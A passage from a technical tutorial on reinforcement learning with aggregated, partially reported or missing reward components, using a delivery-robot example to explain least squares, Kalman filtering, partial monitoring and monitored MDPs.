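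MacGlashan and colleagues found that predictions for the crash penalty sometimes drifted above zero, so they forced them to stay negative. This made the values easier to interpret but didn't change how well the agent learned. An error is harder to notice when the prediction has the right sign. If the robot expected to break 0.1 items on the cobbled street instead of 0.5, nothing in the display would look odd. To find the error, someone would have to count the items that broke and compare the count with the prediction.

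## Recovering the components when only their total is reported

If the company reports only one total per day, there is no count of breakages to compare with the robot's predictions. But the robot has a record of what it did each day, so each total gives it an equation. With enough equations, it can calculate how much each thing it did added to or subtracted from the total.

Suppose the total depends on how many parcels the robot delivers, how many heavy loads it carries and how many trips it drives fast.

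| Day | Parcels | Heavy loads | Fast trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 30 |

Let $p$, $h$ and $f$ be the unknown effects of one parcel, one heavy load and one fast trip. Adding the equations for days 1 and 2 gives $5p + h + f = 40$, and subtracting the equation for day 3 leaves $p = 10$. Then $h = -4$ and $f = -6$.

Real totals are noisy, so a learner needs more days than unknowns. It can then use least squares, which picks the effects whose predicted totals have the smallest sum of squared errors. Efroni and colleagues use this method to estimate the reward for each action in each state. Put each day's counts in a row of a matrix $D$ and the totals in a list $y$. The estimated effects are

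$$\hat r = (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that pulls the estimates slightly towards zero. Without $\lambda$, the formula works only if $D$ has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. If this rank condition holds, the totals identify every effect.

### Causes that always coincide

Now suppose the robot drives fast whenever it carries a heavy load, and never otherwise.

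| Day | Parcels | Heavy loads | Fast trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 30 |

These totals still give $p = 10$, but they show only that $h + f = -10$. More days like these wouldn't separate the two effects. Driving slowly with a heavy load would gain 10 if the whole loss comes from speed, but nothing if it all comes from the load, so the company can't tell whether slowing down for heavy loads would help.

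The data still determine the value of policies that keep heavy loads and fast trips together. A day with six parcels, one heavy load and one fast trip earns 60 − 10 = 50, however the loss of 10 is divided between load and speed. In general, the data determine a policy's value if the policy's expected counts are a weighted sum of the rows of $D$.

The $\lambda$ in the formula can hide this problem, because it makes least squares return an answer even when the rank condition fails. Here a very small $\lambda$ gives $h$ and $f$ values of about −5 each. The even split comes from $\lambda$ pulling both estimates towards zero, not from the data.

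A learner that chooses its own trips can avoid such coincidences. One algorithm by Du and colleagues starts with a mix of policies chosen to measure the worst-measured combination of effects as well as possible. They assume that some mix satisfies the rank condition. If none does, perhaps because the robot's motor speeds up automatically under a heavy load, no policy can separate the two effects, and the robot needs only their sum. Learning from old data is risky when the data never separates two effects that a new policy would separate.

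### Moving a constant between components

Suppose someone adds 2 to the parcel reward at every step and subtracts 2 from the breakage reward, with both weights equal to 1. Every total stays the same, so a learner that sees only totals can't detect the change. It doesn't need to detect the change to find the best policy for the total, because that policy stays the same too.

In a task that never ends, each component's value changes by the same amount for every action. At $\gamma = 0.9$, every parcel value rises by $2/(1-0.9) = 20$ and every breakage value falls by 20. The differences between actions don't change, so a reward difference explanation would be the same. But a person who reads one component value in isolation could mistake this constant shift for an expected parcel or breakage.

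The constant has to be the same everywhere. Moving 2 from parcels to breakages only on cobbled streets would also leave every total unchanged, but it would change the explanation of why the robot avoids those streets.

A similar ambiguity arises when people report only which of two trips they prefer. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, note that such comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every trip's return. The constant doesn't change which policy is best, so this ambiguity is harmless too.

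### Filtering out everyone else's rewards

A robot paid by its fleet's total may know its own position but not what the other robots are doing, so it can't write down the full equation. Chang, Ho and Kaelbling (2003), in *All learning is local*, handle this by putting everything the agent can't see into one slowly drifting number. If the agent is in state $i$ at time $t$, the total it receives is

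$$g_t = r(i) + b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + z_t.$$

Here $r(i)$ is the agent's own reward in that state, $b_t$ is the remainder, and $z_t$ is a normally distributed random change with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w$.

The agent estimates these quantities with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking hidden quantities from a stream of measurements. The list $\hat x$ holds its estimates of the reward in every state and of the remainder. A matrix $P$ records how uncertain they are and how their errors are related. At each step, the filter first adds $\sigma_w$ to the remainder's variance to allow for drift, which gives $P'$. It then uses the new total:

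$$
\begin{aligned}
K_t &= P'_t C^\top (C P'_t C^\top)^{-1} \\
\hat x_t &= \hat x_{t-1} + K_t\,(g_t - C\hat x_{t-1}) \\
P_t &= (I - K_t C)P'_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The row $C$ has a 1 for the current state's reward, a 1 for the remainder and zeros elsewhere, so $C\hat x_{t-1}$ is the total the agent expected. The gain $K_t$ divides the difference between the reported total and the expected total among the estimates.

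Suppose the agent expects a reward of 3 and a remainder of 10 but receives a total of 18, a surprise of 5. If the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated, with variance 4 for the reward and 1 for the remainder, the agent adds 80% of the surprise to its reward estimate, raising it to 7, and the rest to the remainder, raising it to 11. As the agent revisits the state, it becomes more certain of the reward and adds a smaller share of later surprises to that estimate. It runs ordinary Q-learning on the estimated rewards instead of the totals.

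Chang and colleagues first tested the filter on a five-by-five grid where a drifting remainder hid the rewards. The true rewards ranged from 0 to 20, but the signal reached 250. Q-learning on the raw signal failed to find a good policy, while the filtering agent found the best one.

The agent's reward estimates were all about 4 too low. Most states had a true reward of 0 and an estimate of about −4, and the reward of 20 was estimated at about 16. This offset is another constant that the totals can't determine, because subtracting 4 from every state's reward and adding 4 to the remainder leaves every total the same. Its size depends on the agent's initial guesses. With the test's discount factor of 0.9, the offset lowers every action's value by 40, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. It would matter if the agent could end the task early, since a false penalty of 4 per step would make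 stopping more attractive.

In another test, ten agents each received the sum of all ten agents' rewards. Most of the filtering agents quickly found the best policy. Three settled on slightly worse ones, which the researchers attribute largely to how the agents explored. About half of the ordinary Q-learning agents also found the best policy at first. When the others caught up, the total rose for reasons unrelated to the early learners' actions, and the early learners' performance dropped sharply.

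The other agents' rewards didn't follow the drift model in this test, so the method tolerates some error in its assumptions. However, the ten agents couldn't interfere with each other. If a delivery robot takes the last charging point and other robots deliver less an hour later, the filter will probably treat the loss as drift. The robot would then be no better off than one trained only on its own deliveries.

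### One score for many steps

The same equations apply when a learner gets one score for a whole episode. Efroni and colleagues assume $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and its average depends only on the state and action. Since the learner observes the states and actions, it can count how often each of the $SA$ state-action pairs occurred in an episode and use those counts as a row of $D$.

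If the learner knows the transition probabilities, its regret compared with the best policy is at most of order $SAH\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm behind this bound takes too much computation to be practical. A practical version, which picks policies using randomly perturbed reward estimates, has a bound of $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt{K}$. If this version must also learn the transition probabilities, the bound becomes $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$.

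Recovering the components from a total requires knowing which components were added. Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, study a learner that sees the total but not the states it passed through. They prove that in some problems its regret is at least of order $A^{H/2}\sqrt{K}$, even with only two states at each step. With four actions ($A = 4$) and 20 steps ($H = 20$), $A^{H/2}$ is about a million.

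Du and colleagues study episodes scored in $m$ equal segments, with independent noise at every step and known transition probabilities. They prove that regret is at most of order $SA\sqrt{HK}$ and, in the worst case, at least of order $\sqrt{SAHK}$. Apart from a logarithm, neither bound depends on $m$, so more frequent scoring barely changes them. For a single score per episode, the upper bound improves on Efroni and colleagues' by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

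More scores per episode help so little because the learner only needs to know which policy has the highest total for the whole episode. Suppose each of 100 steps adds independent noise with variance 1. A single score for the episode has noise with variance 100. Ten segment scores each have noise with variance 10, so their sum also has noise with variance 100.

This is compatible with the earlier result for 400 robots, where separate rewards greatly reduced the number of trials, because Du and colleagues' bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{SA}$. If we treat the fleet's morning as one episode with 400 steps, one for each robot's choice between two routes, then $SA = 800$ and the bounds differ by a factor of about 28. In the noisy version of that problem, separate rewards reduced the observations needed by a factor of 400, which corresponds to a factor of 20 in regret and so falls within the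 gap between the bounds.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap between the upper and lower bounds for a broader class of problems, where each step's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with unknown weights. With known transition probabilities, both bounds are of order $d\sqrt{HK}$ for any number of segments. Even a single step's reward can mix all $d$ unknown weights, so a learner that receives a score at every step may still have to separate a total into its components.

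The number of segments matters much more when a rater gives only a thumbs up or down. Du and colleagues assume that a segment with hidden sum $x$ gets a thumbs up with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. A trip with a sum of 10 gets a thumbs up 99.995% of the time, and a better trip with a sum of 12 gets one 99.999% of the time. A learner would need a huge number of ratings to tell them apart. If each trip is split into ten equal segments, the segments have sums of 1 and 1.2, and the probabilities are 73% and 77%.

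The regret bound for these ratings contains the factor $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a step's reward and $m$ is the number of segments. Du and colleagues prove that a nearly identical exponential factor is unavoidable. In their experiments, $H = 100$ and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, so the factor in the bound is about 72 billion for one segment and 3.5 for twenty. Regret fell steeply as they added segments, but it barely changed when they used numerical scores instead.

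### Learning step rewards from old data

An offline learner has to use trajectories that have already been recorded. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare outcome supervision, which gives one total reward per trajectory, with process supervision, which gives a reward for every step. Their method uses least squares to fit a model of step rewards to the totals from half of the trajectories. It then uses that model to fill in the step rewards for the other half, and runs any standard offline algorithm on the result.

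They assume that the true reward function belongs to a known set $\mathcal R$ of candidates and that each trajectory's total lies between 0 and 1. They also assume that the data cover the policies under consideration. At each step, they divide the probability of each state-action pair under the new policy $\pi$ by its probability in the data, and the largest ratio is the coverage coefficient $C$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value of $\pi$ is at most of order

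$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories.

This result is much better than we would expect from a simple argument. Suppose a road has 20 junctions in a row, with two lanes from each junction to the next, and the recorded trips chose lanes at random. If a new policy always takes a fixed lane from each junction, its full route appears in only about one in a million trips, but each of its lanes appears in half of the trips, so $C$ is only 2.

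Errors in the learned rewards that cancel in the recorded totals also cancel on new routes. Suppose the learned rewards are too high before junction 10 and too low after it. The estimate for a later lane is the same whichever lanes came before it, so if the error before the junction differed between routes, no fixed error after it could cancel it on every route. The only error that can go undetected is therefore a constant moved from one part of the trip to the other. This error also cancels on a new route, because that route includes both parts. Jia and colleagues make this argument precise for states that the recorded trips visit often enough.

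The heavy-load data fail the coverage condition. They include no slow driving, so $C$ is infinite for a policy that drives slowly with a heavy load.

Ren and Xie calculate more exactly how much extra data a learner needs when it sees only totals. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the goal is a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With good coverage, about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough, and some problems require that many. The known lower bound for step rewards is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so having only a total increases the number of trajectories needed by a factor of $H$. The increase can be far greater if the outcome isn't a sum. If a trip counts as a success only when all $H$ steps succeed, the learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, because nearly every recorded outcome can be a failure.

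Online learners, which collect their own data, can also learn from totals alone. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs a number of episodes proportional to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ and to a measure of how varied the reachable situations are. The algorithm estimates rewards and values together, because a learner that settled on a reward model first could wrongly conclude that a situation was worthless and never return to collect the data that would correct the mistake.

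But Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem with $d$ features where a learner can learn from about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes with step rewards, while the number it needs with totals grows exponentially with $d$. Step rewards let the learner use a simple structure that is hard to see in the totals. A simple reward function is therefore not enough to make totals nearly as useful as step rewards, though good coverage is.

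This limits what Jia and colleagues' result implies for language models. When each token is an action, the state contains all the text so far, so different openings never lead to the same state. Covering every state and action then means covering every complete response, so the result loses its advantage over the simple argument. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for token-level training on preferences.

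Developers who can restart a model partway through a solution and see the outcome can use the advantages of any fixed policy $\mu$ as step rewards. The expected sum of these advantages under a new policy $\pi$ equals $\pi$'s value minus $\mu$'s value, so the best policy doesn't change. Q-values don't have this property because their sum counts the same future reward at every step before it arrives, so a policy could score higher by taking longer to collect it.

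### Inventing a decomposition

Unlike the delivery robot, a program that receives only the score of an Atari game has no list of things to count. It could try to split the score into components itself, but any function $f(s)$ gives a valid split of the reward $R(s)$ into $f(s)$ and $R(s) - f(s)$. Each state provides one equation for two unknowns, and more play doesn't add a second equation for that state.

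Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, point out two useless splits that fit perfectly. One gives each of $n$ components $1/n$ of the reward, and the other puts the whole reward in one component. To rule these out, they look for components that an agent can collect separately. Let $\pi_j$ be the best policy for component $j$, and let $U_i^{\pi_j}$ be the value of component $i$ under that policy. Their method maximises

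$$\sum_i U_i^{\pi_i} - \sum_{i\ne j} U_i^{\pi_j},$$

averaged over starting states. A split scores well if pursuing one component brings in a lot of it and little of the others.

Grimm and Singh tested this on a grid with a reward in each corner. With four components, the method assigned one corner to each. With two, it assigned half of the grid to each. If the corners are worth the same, splitting the grid the other way would score equally well by symmetry, so even this criterion doesn't always determine a unique split. Some runs got stuck on poor splits, including one that put all four corners in the same component, so in their main experiments they ran the method four times and kept the best-scoring split. The method also requires restarting the environment from chosen states, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

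The method couldn't recover the delivery robot's components either. Its neural network gives each component a positive share of the reward in each state, and the shares add up to 1. If the robot delivers a parcel and breaks a vase at the same kerb, the total is 10 − 30 = −20. The method could split this into −5 and −15, but not into 10 and −30.

Lin and colleagues' method does not need restarts. Their network predicts separate probability distributions for two or three parts of the return and combines them into a distribution for the total, treating the parts as independent. Training compares only the combined distribution with the game's score. An extra term in the training objective favours parts whose best actions lead to different predicted returns, to discourage the useless splits.

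Over three runs, the method averaged a higher score than Rainbow, an advanced version of DQN, on all six Atari games tested. But better play doesn't prove that the parts match the game's scoring rules. In *Seaquest*, one part mainly corresponded to shooting sharks, while the other covered both rescuing divers and refilling oxygen. The submarine does both at the surface, so they happen together, much as heavy loads and fast driving did. An occasional report about the divers alone would help separate them.

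## Learning when a component is reported only some of the time

Suppose the company reports breakages separately, but only for parcels that an inspector opens. The robot can leave a parcel on the doorstep, where the contents break 20% of the time, or hand it in at a staffed counter, where they break 10% of the time. The inspector opens one in ten doorstep parcels and nine in ten counter parcels. If the robot counts every unopened parcel as unbroken, it will estimate breakage rates of about 2% for the doorstep and 9% for the counter, so the doorstep will wrongly look safer.

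| | Doorstep | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| True breakages per parcel | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Share of parcels opened | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Recorded breakages per parcel | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Recorded breakages divided by share opened | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Dividing by the share of parcels opened restores the right order. Let $b_i$ be 1 if parcel $i$ is broken and 0 if not, let $o_i$ be 1 if the inspector opened it, and let $p_i$ be the chance of that. The corrected breakage rate over $n$ parcels is

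$$\hat b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{o_i}{p_i}\, b_i.$$

A parcel contributes $b_i/p_i$ with probability $p_i$ and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is exactly $b_i$.

### When the correction works

The formula requires every $p_i$ to be above zero. If the inspector never opened doorstep parcels, their breakage rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The robot must also know $p_i$ or estimate it, which is easy if it can count the opened parcels.

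A third condition, which is harder to check, is that the inspector's decision to open a parcel does not depend on whether the contents are broken, given everything the robot has recorded. Suppose 30 parcels in 100 rattle, and 18 of those are broken, while only 2 of the 70 silent ones are. The inspector opens half of the rattling parcels and a tenth of the silent ones. On average, the inspector opens 22 parcels and finds 9.2 broken, a rate of 42% when the true rate is 20%. The robot can correct this only if it recorded which parcels rattled. It would then count each breakage twice if the parcel rattled and ten times if it didn't, which gives 9 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 20 broken parcels in 100.

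Customer complaints are worse, because customers don't complain when a vase arrives intact. The robot could still correct the count if it knew what share of breakages lead to complaints. But it can't learn that share from the complaints, since it receives no complaint either when a vase is intact or when a breakage goes unreported.

Even when all three conditions hold, rare reports make the estimate noisy. Each breakage found on a doorstep counts as ten, so the variance per parcel is 1.96, compared with 0.16 if the inspector opened every parcel. The robot would need about 12 times as many doorstep deliveries to estimate the breakage rate as precisely.

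### Filling the gaps with other rewards

The robot might have a sensor that records every jolt, and jolts help to predict breakages. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) studies how to use such signals in off-policy learning, where a learner must find a new policy from the records of an old one. For example, an online shop records every click but may wait weeks to learn about a purchase. Purchases are the target reward, which the learner observes only sometimes, and clicks are a secondary reward, which it always observes.

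Off-policy learning needs a separate reweighting. If the old policy chose the counter 10% of the time and the new one would choose it 50% of the time, each counter record has to count five times. If the learner observes only 20% of the target rewards, each counter record with an observed reward counts 5 × 5 = 25 times, and a few records can determine the result.

The learner could avoid the second factor by training on the secondary rewards alone. But a shop that maximises clicks may learn to show products that people click on and don't buy, and more data won't correct that. Takehi and colleagues instead use the secondary rewards to make a prediction $\hat q$ of the target reward. At the core of their method, the reward in each record becomes

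$$\tilde r = \hat q + \frac{o}{p}\,(r - \hat q).$$

The learner uses the prediction when the target reward $r$ is missing. When $r$ is observed, the learner also adds the prediction's error, multiplied by $1/p$ to account for the errors it didn't observe.

The result is correct on average even if the prediction is poor. Suppose the robot predicts a breakage rate of 0.8 after a hard jolt, the true rate is 0.5, and the inspector opens 10% of parcels. An unopened parcel counts as 0.8, an opened broken one as 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8, and an opened intact one as 0.8 − 10 × 0.8 = −7.2. The average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 2.8 − 0.05 × 7.2 = 0.5. The variance is 3.3, compared with 4.75 for the simple correction. An accurate prediction of 0.5 would reduce it to 2.5.

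Takehi and colleagues prove that secondary rewards reduce the variance whenever they make the prediction more accurate. The reduction is proportional to $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of target rewards the learner sees. This factor is 4 when $p$ is 20% and 0.11 when $p$ is 90%.

They tested the method on simulated data with 2,000 records, ten actions and five secondary rewards. It found better policies than reweighting alone at every reporting rate they tried. They also used data from a video platform where 1,411 users had watched all 3,317 videos. The target was the ratio of a user's watch time to the video's length, and it was available to the learner for 20% of records. The new method again did clearly better than the alternatives. But two of the four secondary rewards indicated whether that ratio was above 2 or below 0.5, so the learner always had some information about the target,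 even when it was hidden. The researchers also hid the rewards at random, which guaranteed the third condition. That condition might not hold on a real platform, because people who rate a video may like it more than those who don't.

When the designers care about both kinds of reward, it can help to train with weights that differ from those in the true objective. Estimates of the secondary rewards are less noisy, so giving these rewards more weight in training makes the updates steadier but introduces some bias. In the simulations, the true objective gave the secondary rewards a weight of 0.3 by default. Takehi and colleagues chose the training weight by testing policies on held-out records under the true weights. Policies trained with the tuned weight did better than those trained with the true one, especially on the video data when reports were rare and there were few records.

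### Paying to see a component

So far the robot has had no control over the inspector. If the robot can open parcels itself, it has to decide how often doing so is worthwhile. The theory of partial monitoring covers such decisions when there are finitely many actions and outcomes and no state carries over from one round to the next. The learner knows the loss for every action under every outcome, but after acting it sees only a signal, which may or may not reveal the outcome.

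*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) compares two problems that look alike. In the first, a grower either sells an apple or tastes it. In the second, a mail program marks a message as spam, marks it as legitimate or asks the user. The versions below use parcels in place of apples and mail.

| Problem | Action | Cost if broken | Cost if intact | What the robot sees |
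|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | Deliver unopened | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Orchard | Open | 0 | 1 | The contents |
| Mail | Deliver unopened | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Mail | Return unopened | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| Mail | Open | 1 | 1 | The contents |

In the orchard problem, opening is the best action when the share of broken parcels is more than half. If that share is close to half, the robot needs many inspections to find out which action is better, but each unnecessary one loses little reward. The lowest achievable regret grows as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ parcels, ignoring logarithmic factors.

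In the mail problem, opening is never the best action. It always costs 1, while the better of the other two costs at most 0.5 on average. Suppose the robot opens $m$ parcels and then commits to delivering or returning the rest. Its estimate of the breakage rate is off by about $1/\sqrt m$, so it may lose about that much on every later parcel. Ignoring constants, the regret is

$$m + \frac{T}{\sqrt m},$$

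which is smallest when $m$ is about $T^{2/3}$. The regret then also grows as $T^{2/3}$, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. For a million parcels, this means on the order of 10,000 inspections.

Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, show that there are only four possible growth rates.

| Class | Regret | Regret at $T$ = 1,000,000, ignoring constants | When it applies |
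|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | One action is at least as good as the others whatever happens |
| Easy | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 | The learner can compare neighbouring actions by taking them |
| Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | Some of these comparisons require a different, worse action |
| Hopeless | $T$ | 1,000,000 | No action provides the information for some comparison |

Two actions are neighbours if a small change in how often the outcomes occur can switch the best action from one to the other. In the mail problem, delivering and returning are neighbours, but the robot can compare them only by opening parcels. For games where an adversary picks the outcomes, Bartók and colleagues left out some special cases. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) classifies all finite games, up to logarithmic factors.

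A problem can be hopeless even if the learner can tell most outcomes apart. Bartók and colleagues give an example with two actions and six outcomes. From the first outcome to the sixth, the first action's loss rises from 1 to 6 and the second's falls from 6 to 1. The learner can identify each of the first four outcomes but gets the same signal for the fifth and sixth. Suppose it sees the first outcome 45% of the time and the shared signal 55% of the time. If the shared signal always means the fifth outcome, the first action is better by 0.6 per round on average. If it always means the sixth, the second action is better by 0.5. Both cases produce the same signals, so more rounds won't show the learner which action is better.

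### Why optimism fails

In many tasks, what the agent sees now depends on something it did much earlier, such as switching on a camera. Monitored Markov decision processes model this with a monitor that shows or hides each reward and has its own state, which the agent's actions can change. Active reinforcement learning is a special case in which the agent can accept a penalty at any step to see the current reward.

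*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses the button example described earlier to show why optimism, a standard way of exploring, fails when the agent doesn't always see the reward. An optimistic agent starts with high estimates for everything it hasn't tried. When it sees that a reward is low, it lowers that estimate and looks elsewhere, but it can't do this if the reward is hidden.

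The agent starts in a corridor with a small coin one step to its left and a large coin at the far right. It must press a button, which carries a penalty, before it can see what a coin is worth. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the large coin is five steps away, and the agent assumes that both coins are worth 1. The left coin then has a value of 0.9 and the right one 0.59, so the agent goes left. It collects the coin without seeing the reward, so its estimate stays at 1 and it goes left again in every later episode. Pressing the button only adds a penalty to any plan, so the agent never presses it.

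Adding visible rewards elsewhere doesn't solve the problem. If every step has a visible penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin, the agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner. Posterior sampling, another common method, can fail for the same reason. It picks one plausible version of the task at random and acts as well as possible in that version, but pressing the button isn't the best action in any version.

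Parisi and colleagues' remedy is to explore without using reward estimates. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, including the monitor's states, and picks the least-tried pair as a goal. It then compares

$$\beta_t = \frac{\log t}{N_t}$$

with a fixed threshold, where $N_t$ is the number of times it has tried that pair. If $\beta_t$ is above the threshold, the agent heads for the goal, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. To find its way, it learns a separate set of values from an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which it can always see.

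Because $\log t$ keeps growing, the agent keeps trying every action, but the growth is so slow that the share of time spent exploring falls towards zero. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour converges to the best policy if the agent can get from any situation to any other, any reward the monitor reports is correct, and every reward is visible under some circumstances.

The experiments used small grids and corridors, with 100 runs of each combination. In one version, the monitor randomly hid non-zero rewards half the time. To see rewards in the others, the agent had to take a penalty of 0.2, press a button, find the right expert or complete a sequence of penalized actions. All the agents filled in missing rewards with the average they had seen for the same state and action. Only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor.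 The optimistic agent did extremely well when all rewards were visible and the environment was predictable, but even hiding rewards at random made it settle on worse policies.

The method incurs large penalties to get this information. On an empty six-by-six grid where the agent could choose to see each reward for a penalty of 0.2, it saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps. The penalties totaled about 1,500, while the large coin was worth 1. The agent never reached the threshold for exploiting what it had learned, so it explored throughout training. The researchers measured success by testing the learned policy separately, without exploration.

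### Being cautious about rewards that never appear

If some rewards can never be observed, no amount of exploration can guarantee finding the best policy. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore aim for the policy that would be best if every such reward had its lowest possible value. In their example, one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. An agent following their policy assumes the third path leads to a snake, so it chooses the gold.

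An agent that was too cautious would stop trying to observe new rewards, because it would assume the worst about every reward it hadn't seen. So in some episodes, the algorithm gives the agent an artificial reward for observing rewards it has never seen before. In the others, the agent follows the best cautious policy it has found.

To decide where to look, the algorithm estimates how likely a reward is to appear after $N$ failed attempts. At a confidence level set by a constant $c$, the chance of seeing it is at most

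$$1 - e^{-c/N}.$$

With $c = 3$, which corresponds to about 95% confidence, this limit is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually makes less effort to get rewards that don't appear.

Kazemipour and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than the cautious target. The limit is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If a camera works one time in twenty, the limit is twenty times as high as for a camera that always works. They show that this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable in a simpler problem.

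On 48 test problems from Parisi and colleagues' work, the algorithm did significantly better than directed exploration on 43 and about as well on the other five. On a further problem, some cells had a penalty of 10 that the agent could never see. The cautious algorithm learned to avoid those cells, even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time. It needed 30% fewer steps when it was given the monitor's rules in advance. With directed exploration, the agent kept entering the cells because its reward estimates for them stayed at their random starting values. Kazemipour and colleagues note that starting those estimates low would have fixed this.

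Caution was bound to help in that test because the hidden rewards were as bad as possible. When they are not, caution can make an agent avoid good options. If the delivery robot could never see breakages on cobbled streets, for example, it would have to assume that it broke everything there, and would avoid those streets even if they were safe.

### Guessing from similar situations

A neural network can fill in missing rewards less drastically, by treating similar situations alike. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* reports tests with a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a ten-by-ten room. The robot gains 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. In the first test, it also lost 0.2 each time it chose to see its reward.

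When the robot counted missing rewards as zero, it learned to ask for monitoring all the time. When it left out the steps with missing rewards, it asked whenever it watered a plant, because it had learned about watering only from steps when it had asked for monitoring. A third version trained a network to predict the rewards and used the predictions in place of the missing ones. This version quickly stopped asking and still watered the plants properly.

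In the next test, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. It cared for the plants on the right almost as well as those on the left. Nothing in its data showed that plants on the right needed water, but the network generalized from the plants on the left. This generalization failed when the researchers put cacti in the right half, where watering a cactus reduces the reward by 1. The cacti looked different to the robot, but it watered them about as often as the other plants.

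To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. They repeatedly drew ten of these and trained the policy on the five that gave it the lowest scores. This time the left half contained both ordinary plants and cacti, and the right half also had plants of unfamiliar kinds. With a single network, the robot watered one unfamiliar kind about four times per episode, although this varied a lot between runs. The cautious version watered it a fifth as often and watered ordinary plants slightly more. This method works only when the networks disagree about the unfamiliar case, because if they all make the same mistake, the lowest scores contain it too.

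### Using structure in place of observation

Guessing missing values is safer when they are related to the observed ones by a known kind of structure. Dasarathy, Gattani and Jain (2026) prove this in *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Partially Observed Actions* for a related problem, where the learner sees every reward but only part of each action's description.

Suppose the robot chooses among eight routes each morning, and 30 numbers describe each route, such as kerb height, slope and traffic. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers plus noise, with unknown weights. The robot sees each number with probability $p$. In general, the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. But suppose all 30 numbers are combinations of three underlying ones, perhaps the street's age, steepness and popularity. At $p = 0.3$ the robot sees about nine numbers per route, which gives it about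 nine equations for three unknowns. It can solve these and fill in the rest of the 30 numbers.

The robot first has to learn how the numbers are related, and it can learn this only from pairs it sees together. Each pair is visible with probability $p^2$, so the algorithm divides the products of visible pairs by $p^2$, much as the delivery robot divided breakages by the share of parcels opened. It then fills in the missing numbers by least squares and runs a standard bandit algorithm on the three underlying numbers.

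With $m$ underlying numbers and $K$ options per round, the regret is at most of order

$$m\sqrt T + \frac{\kappa\, m\sqrt T}{p^2\sqrt K},$$

apart from logarithms and a start-up cost. The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1 and is larger when some underlying numbers hardly vary. Halving $p$ quadruples the second term, but the growth with $T$ stays at $\sqrt T$. To achieve this, the algorithm has to keep re-estimating the relationships. If it estimated them once and then stopped, it would face the same trade-off as the robot opening parcels, and their analysis gives a regret that grows as $T^{2/3}$.

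In simulations with 30 numbers, three underlying ones and eight options, Dasarathy and colleagues compared the method with one that replaced missing numbers with zeros. Using zeros was competitive when 80% of the numbers were visible, but much worse when few were. They assume that the numbers go missing at random, and leave open the case where which numbers are missing carries information.

They don't study missing rewards, but similar reasoning would apply to components that rise and fall together. If breakages always followed from the robot's speed and load, the robot could learn the relationship from a few reports and work out the rest. The theorem also requires that no single number contain much of the structure alone, because that structure couldn't be recovered from the other numbers if that one were missing. Similarly, the robot couldn't work out a missing component that was unrelated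 to everything else it measures.

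## When leaving out a component does no harm

If nobody reports breakages and nothing else predicts them, the robot can only maximise the components it receives. The company may lose a lot, a little or nothing as a result. It can calculate an upper limit on the loss in a few steps, without measuring the missing component.

### The most an omission can cost

Split the value of a policy $\pi$ into a visible part and a hidden part, with the weights included:

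$$J(\pi) = J_{\text{vis}}(\pi) + J_{\text{hid}}(\pi).$$

Let $\pi_v$ be the policy with the highest visible value and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest total. By choosing $\pi_v$, the robot loses

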